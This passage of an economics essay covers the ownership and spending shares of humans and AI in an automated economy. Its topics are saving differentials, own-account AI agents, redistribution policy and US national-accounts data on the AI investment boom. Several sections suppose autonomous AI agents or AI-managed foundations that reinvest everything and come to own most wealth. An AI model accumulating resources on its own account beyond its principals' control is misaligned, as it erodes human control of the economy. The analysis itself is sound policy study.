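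The example takes *g* as given, but growth depends on how much everybody consumes. If people owned everything and consumed 2 per cent of it, total wealth would grow by only 8 per cent a year and their share would stay at 100 per cent. Their share falls only if there are other owners who consume less. Suppose that own-account agents own the rest, earn the same 10 per cent and reinvest all of it:

| Human ownership share at the start | After 100 years |
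|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

Human wealth still grows nearly 3,000-fold in every row of the table. Humans' share of wealth falls slowly while they own almost everything, so the outcome depends heavily on whether own-account agents ever acquire an initial share, and how large it is.

People may also earn less on their wealth than other owners do. If they earned 7 per cent while total wealth grew by 10 per cent, their share would fall to 0.7 per cent of its starting value in a century, even though their wealth would grow about 150-fold. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think a gap like this is likely. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which are of little use for making robots or computers. Most of a house's value isn't in the land either, since the price of a median US house would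 buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and small investors can't buy into them. Trammell played this problem down on the podcast, because private companies account for well under a fifth of the value of sizeable US companies.

People with few savings face a more urgent problem, which averages don't show. At a return of 10 per cent, someone who needs $20,000 a year can live indefinitely on $200,000, but with $100,000 they would run out in about seven years. Trammell and Patel report that a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

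### Whoever saves most

Shares of ownership depend on differences in saving, so those who save the most, whether people, firms or AI systems, end up owning the most. Patel concluded from this that what these owners want will determine what the economy produces. A few high savers are enough for this to happen. If an owner with 1 per cent of all wealth reinvested everything while everyone else consumed 2 per cent of their wealth a year, that owner would hold half of all wealth after about 230 years.

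Attitudes to risk also affect who keeps their wealth. If a bet triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half, someone who always stakes everything will soon be ruined, and someone who never bets will stay where they are. Staking a quarter of one's money each time gives the fastest typical growth, about 6 per cent per bet. This is an example of the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, those who follow something close to the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

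Some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit. Trammell says they don't already own the world because they died, and then their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Imas added that rich people mostly want to be admired, which is why so many of them built libraries. An AI system wouldn't die or have heirs, and it might not care about admiration. Trammell and Patel expect more families to set up trusts that stop descendants from spending the money quickly, so human fortunes may also last longer in future.

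Imas suggested that evolution might favour people who like dealing with other people, because they are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce. Such selection would also have little effect on who owns things, since a large family divides its inheritance among more heirs. Trammell and Patel think high birth rates would win out only if governments capped inequality.

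The argument is about the very long run, and 230 years is ample time for a tax or a revolution. But a wider gap in saving would shorten that time. If everybody else consumed 5 per cent of their wealth a year, the same owner would reach half in about 92 years.

### Owners on paper

AI systems can't yet compete for wealth in their own names. Under American law, only people and legal entities such as companies can own property. An AI system is neither, so whatever it earns belongs to someone else. The state laws mentioned earlier, which deny AI systems personhood, are meant to prevent that from changing. Proposals such as Salib and Goldstein's would let AI systems own property.

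Wealth can still build up with no active human beneficiary, as in the earlier case of companies that reinvest everything and pay their owners nothing. Foundations have a mission and don't even have shareholders. If a foundation existed to advance computing and its trustees approved whatever its AI manager proposed, it would be very close to an own-account agent.

US foundations must spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel point out that this would do little to limit their growth in an automated economy with much higher returns. At a return of 30 per cent, a foundation that paid out 5 per cent would still grow by 25 per cent a year. A foundation like this one might also meet the requirement by buying more computers.

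*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of policies for an automated economy, treats income that goes to autonomous AI like income that goes to foreign owners. Both lower domestic incomes by the same amount. The comparison helps show who receives what, but foreign owners are people who buy food and medicine, which gives firms a reason to make those goods, and own-account agents might not buy them.

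### Capital or a monthly payment

Growiec and colleagues expect almost all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, because AI software is easy to copy and hardware isn't. They conclude that only policies that spread ownership of this capital, or the income from it, would permanently reduce inequality. The main options are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in companies or equipment, and a universal basic income funded by taxes on capital. Restrepo suggests a variant in which compute is a public resource, like land, and everyone receives a share of what it earns.

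An example shows how the two differ. Suppose the government taxes all wealth, including that of own-account agents, at 1 per cent a year and divides the money equally among people. As before, everyone earns 10 per cent, people consume 2 per cent of their own wealth, and the agents consume nothing.

| | People receive capital and keep it invested | People receive income and spend it |
|---|---|---|
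| Human ownership share in the long run | 50% | close to 0% |
| Human spending per year in the long run | 1% of all wealth | 1% of all wealth |
| If the government repeals the tax | People still own half of everything | People have almost nothing |

With capital grants, humans' ownership share settles at the tax rate divided by the fraction of their wealth that they consume, which is one half in this case. Human spending is the same under both policies while the tax lasts, so businesses would see no difference between them until it ended.

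Imas worries that people who relied on a basic income for their basic needs would depend on whoever held office, whereas today they can earn money by working. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, has the same weakness. Shares are private property, so a government would have to confiscate them to get them back, which is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

Giving people capital has its own problems. Somebody must choose which shares to hand out, and Patel asked what would happen if the government picked Anthropic and an unknown robotics company then took over Anthropic's business. Grants also take years to produce much income, whereas a basic income helps someone who lost their job last month. People could also sell their shares and spend the money. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, so that one generation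 of a family doesn't use up what all its descendants would have to live on.

A basic income has to grow with the economy. A payment that only follows consumer prices will still buy the same groceries, but it will shrink as a fraction of all spending and fall behind the price of land. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie it to income from capital. Grants of capital need no such rule, because their returns rise with everyone else's.

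The source of the money matters as much as its form. Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax, shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving in an economy where capital alone drives growth. But it also wouldn't stop capital from eventually becoming completely concentrated. An own-account agent that spends all its income on more chips is investing and pays no consumption tax, so people would mostly be taxing one another. An inheritance tax, which Trammell and Patel favour for human fortunes, would raise nothing from an owner that never dies. Land taxes are hard to avoid, but they can't raise more than natural resources earn, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 per cent of world income.

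That leaves taxes on wealth itself, or a rule that forces big savers to spend. These reach owners who only accumulate, but the owners can move. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the other country would have twice as much of the capital in about a decade, and at 100 per cent in less than a year. Robot factories that need no local workers could go almost anywhere, including international waters, so Trammell and Patel think such a tax would need close cooperation between governments. They also expect cooperation to get harder, because a country that attracted most of the capital might soon outgrow all the others combined.

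### Whether voters would keep the money coming

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, are much more confident. In *Life after work*, they expect wages to collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people become far richer. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 per cent of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent today, and they think it will keep rising. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults over $150,000 a year on average.

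They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens enjoy minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They don't think the rich could prevent redistribution, because otherwise the rich would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago. They concede that people who begin with almost no capital might lead dreary lives or even starve, but they consider this risk quite small in rich democracies.

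The trend is real, but it comes from a century in which governments depended on their people as workers and taxpayers. Kulveit et al. and Scott Alexander both expect the pressure to share to weaken once that dependence ends, and a longer series of the same data couldn't show whether they are right. Qatar is also an awkward example, because migrants do nearly all the work there and get few of the benefits, so it is control of the state that protects the citizens. Humans would be in the citizens' position only while they controlled their own states.

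Trammell and Patel take a position in between. They think automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes as a reward for hard work. But they warn that an elite with a robot army could put down a revolt without needing anyone's support. In their view, democracy could survive if ordinary people kept some other source of power. One such source is the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread even when production needs hardly anyone. They hope this ability would be enough to win people a say in the laws but not enough to endanger the world, though the range between the two is narrow. Another source is capital, which is why they want to redistribute capital itself and not only the income from it.

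Governments outside the rich democracies might have little to tax, even if they wanted to redistribute. If the AI companies and data centres are abroad, most of the income will be too. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones once their cheap labour loses its value. On the podcast, Trammell suggested that these countries should start buying into AI supply chains now, through national investment funds or by subsidizing their citizens' purchases. Their income would then not depend on foreign voters' generosity, although the countries where the companies operate could still tax the profits or seize the shares.

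## How much weight human consumers have today

People still own the economy and are its main customers. In the United States, households make about two-thirds of final purchases. So far, AI has changed what companies buy far more than who the final buyers are.

### Consumption, investment and pay

Household consumption was 67.7 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024), and had hardly changed in a year. The figure covers almost everything people use, including medical treatment that insurers pay for. It doesn't show who does the spending, and rich households do a disproportionate amount of it.

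Household consumption's share of GDP is also a poor guide to how well people live. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), it reaches 81.8 per cent in 1932. The Depression had made people much poorer, but investment had fallen even more than consumption. By 1941, when the government was rearming, the share was down to 62.7 per cent.

Private investment fell from 18.6 per cent of GDP in 2022 to 17.7 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). The share fell during an AI boom because investment also includes homes, offices and factories. Business equipment rose from 5.0 to 5.4 per cent of GDP during 2025. In the year to early 2026, software, research and similar products rose from 5.5 to 5.7 per cent, while business structures fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, even though they include data centres.

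The boom has since accelerated. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The government's initial estimate showed investment in computers and related equipment growing at a rate of 37.4 per cent. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the same estimate showed investment in housing falling at a rate of 3.3 per cent, and attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building. If Rainey is right, people are already losing some new housing to the boom, though high interest rates would have slowed home building anyway.

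Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is equivalent to about 2 per cent of US GDP, but some of the money goes abroad and some pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

None of this is spending by AI agents. A company that builds a data centre uses money from shareholders or lenders, who expect a return. Korinek points out that the owners and members of large organizations already have limited control over them, and that AI could become another party with a say in how companies spend. But a data centre built for the benefit of investors is still a human purchase, even if they lose money on it.

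Pay has changed more than consumption. Employees' wages and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income from production, so in theory it equals GDP. In 2026, employees are on track to receive less than half of it over a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

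A narrower official measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. On this measure, the labour share fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60 per cent for over a century no longer matches this measure.

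AI can't have started this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr said the fall began in 2001. AI may have sped it up recently, but we can't tell from the labour share alone.

Human shareholders may receive the income that doesn't go to labour, so a low labour share doesn't mean that machines are getting the money. The labour share is more useful as a measure of how many people depend on owning property or on someone else's willingness to support them.

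### Korinek's table, then and now

In 2019 Korinek made an early attempt to measure how much of the economy goes to machines. He relabelled the US accounts for the second quarter of 2018, counting household consumption as human absorption, private investment as machine absorption, and government purchases as shared absorption. The last column below shows the same breakdown with more recent figures.

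| | 2018, annual rate | Share of GDP in 2018 | More recent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (household consumption) | $13.9 trillion | 68% | 67.7% (mid-2024) |
| Machines (private investment) | $3.6 trillion | 18% | 17.7% (2025) |
| Shared (government purchases) | $3.5 trillion | 17% | about 17% |

The 2018 shares add up to 103 per cent because Americans bought more from abroad than they sold there. Humans accounted for about 66 per cent of what Americans bought, and machines and government for about 17 per cent each. The recent figures give almost the same fractions. With GDP at about $33 trillion, humans account for roughly $22 trillion a year and machines for roughly $6 trillion.

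Korinek's slides also put wear and tear on buildings and equipment at $3.3 trillion in 2018. Most of what machines absorbed therefore just replaced what had worn out, though the comparison is loose because the $3.3 trillion includes government property such as roads.

The table is too crude to show much about AI. It counts new family homes, delivery vans and espresso machines alike as machine absorption. Homes and changes in firms' stocks of unsold goods make up nearly 4 of the 17.7 points for 2025, and including them inflates the machine share.

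Korinek also warns that GDP understates how much machines use. Most of what they need to keep running, such as electricity and repairs, counts as a business expense, which doesn't appear separately in GDP. People's food and rent do appear, because they count as consumption.

Suppose households pay a company $100 for maths lessons. The company pays $40 of this to a tutor, who spends it on food. Final purchases are $100 of lessons and $40 of food, or $140. Now the company replaces the tutor with software that uses $40 of electricity. The electricity is an intermediate purchase, so final purchases fall to $100, and in the accounts humans still make all of them. If the electricity counted as a final purchase, as the tutor's food did, final purchases would still be $140 and the human share would be 71 per cent.

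The price of the lessons covers the electricity, just as it covered the wage that paid for the tutor's food. The accounts count the food separately, but a statistician might object that counting the electricity separately would count it twice. This difference arises because the accounts treat people's consumption as the purpose of the economy and machines as a means to it. That is sensible while machines work for people, but it means that machine upkeep could grow enormously without changing Korinek's table.

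Renting computers hides even more of the spending on machines. A company that buys a server is investing, but if it rents the same server by the hour, the rent is an expense. The server still counts as investment by the firm that owns it, but the electricity, cooling and repairs don't. To measure those, statisticians would have to add up what firms spend on running their machines and separate AI systems from other electrical equipment.

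### What AI agents buy

The AI agents available to most people are shopping assistants that can also do other tasks. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, within a month and a half.

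These are delegated agents, and the money belongs to their users. If a Dot orders groceries, statisticians count them as household consumption, just as if the user had bought them in person. The number of accounts also doesn't indicate how much money agents spend, since someone can have an agent for months and never let it buy anything.

Other agents buy inputs for themselves. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a system that lets software pay for data or computing time. When an agent requests a file, the computer that holds it replies with a price. The agent pays in a digital currency tied to the dollar, often a few cents or less, and receives the file. Neither side needs an account with the other. A person or company still has to put money in the agent's wallet and normally wants what the agent produces, though these purchases look more like a machine economy than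 grocery shopping does.

Agents have also run small businesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model manage a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Mao takes the project as a sign that AI could handle business relationships. The model lost money in that first trial, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. The companies behind the experiment bore the losses and would have kept any profit.

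Small trials such as Project Deal provide exact figures, but the figures people quote for whole markets are usually forecasts. McKinsey (2025), in *The agentic commerce opportunity*, projected that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of US retail sales in 2030 and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. Even if that happens, the agents will be placing orders with people's money. The US figure is also less than a twentieth of what American households spend today.

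Transaction counts are even easier to misread. Use of x402 jumped in October 2025 when traders paid through it for PING, a new token with no practical purpose. A speculator who buys a token and sells it an hour later adds two transactions and almost no output. Circular trading between agents also inflates the count. A useful count would include only payments for something the buyer went on to use, and would record who funded the buyer's wallet.

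Official statistics don't do this, because they classify a purchase by who pays for it and what it is for. They would also record purchases an agent makes on its own account as purchases by its legal owner.

If purchases by human-owned firms count as human spending, humans' share of spending is still close to 100 per cent. There may be a few companies or wallets that nobody supervises, but they would have to control hundreds of billions of dollars to make up even 1 per cent of US spending.

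### Mao's warning signs

No statistic tracks AI agents acting on their own account, so the best early evidence of a machine economy may be indirect, such as Mao's three warning signs.

The household share of GDP hasn't clearly fallen. It was 68 per cent in Korinek's table and 67.7 per cent in mid-2024. In the third quarter of 2026, US consumption grew at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent, almost as fast as the economy, according to a Chinese news report on the revised figures, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026).

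But imports can hide a change in the household share of GDP. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Asia, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so neither GDP nor the household share of it changes. Comparing consumption with what Americans buy is therefore better. Brown reports that private demand, which leaves out trade, government and changes in stocks of goods, grew at a rate of 5.8 per cent in the third quarter. Household spending, which makes up nearly 80 per cent of private demand, grew at only 4.2 per cent, so its share fell by about 0.3 percentage points in three months, ignoring price changes.

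That is a fall of more than a point a year if it continues, but any investment boom would have the same effect. Consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, was also rising until it stalled in October. An ordinary boom should eventually lead to more goods for households or more income for investors. To tell whether this one will, statisticians would need to know who buys the computing power from new data centres, so that they could separate services for households, and for firms that supply households, from computing that AI companies use to build more AI. They would also need to know how much of the profit reaches people.

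Mao's second sign is growth with high unemployment and low inflation, which would break Okun's law, the usual tendency for unemployment to fall when output grows quickly. That combination is clearly absent. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Consumer prices in October were 3.8 per cent higher than a year before on the measure Brown reports.

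But the low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the number of people with jobs barely changed, even though the economy was growing. If those million people had kept looking for work without finding it, unemployment would be roughly what it was a year ago.

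AI could have driven some people out of the labour force, but retirement and lower immigration would also shrink it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 328,000 people in November who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them, 120,000 fewer than in October. That is some evidence against a large hidden group of displaced workers. Surveys that followed the same people for several years, combined with records of what their employers automated, would better show whether AI displaced them.

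Low inflation may also be a late sign of a machine economy. Companies building data centres push up the prices of things like chips and electricity, and any fall in prices from cheap AI labour would come later. A machine economy could therefore be well under way before Mao's combination appeared.

His third warning sign, rising profits from sales between businesses and lower staff costs, has partly appeared. Corporate profits grew by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third. Employees' share of income is at a record low. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, according to Rainey, so an hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

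These figures don't measure how much of the profit comes from sales between businesses. Chipmakers' sales to data centres are certainly in that category, but so are a coffee grower's sales to a roaster. A clothing company that cut its staff and kept the same human customers would also have higher profits and a lower wage bill. Some of the chipmakers' gains probably come from the current shortage and may disappear when new factories open. The long decline in the labour share began two decades before today's AI.

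Economists could distinguish between these explanations by using input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, to trace every industry's sales to a final purchase. The existing tables would have to separate computing for AI development from other computing. If computing firms earned a growing share of their income from one another each year while their owners took out less and less to spend, that would be much stronger evidence for Mao's scenario than record profits.
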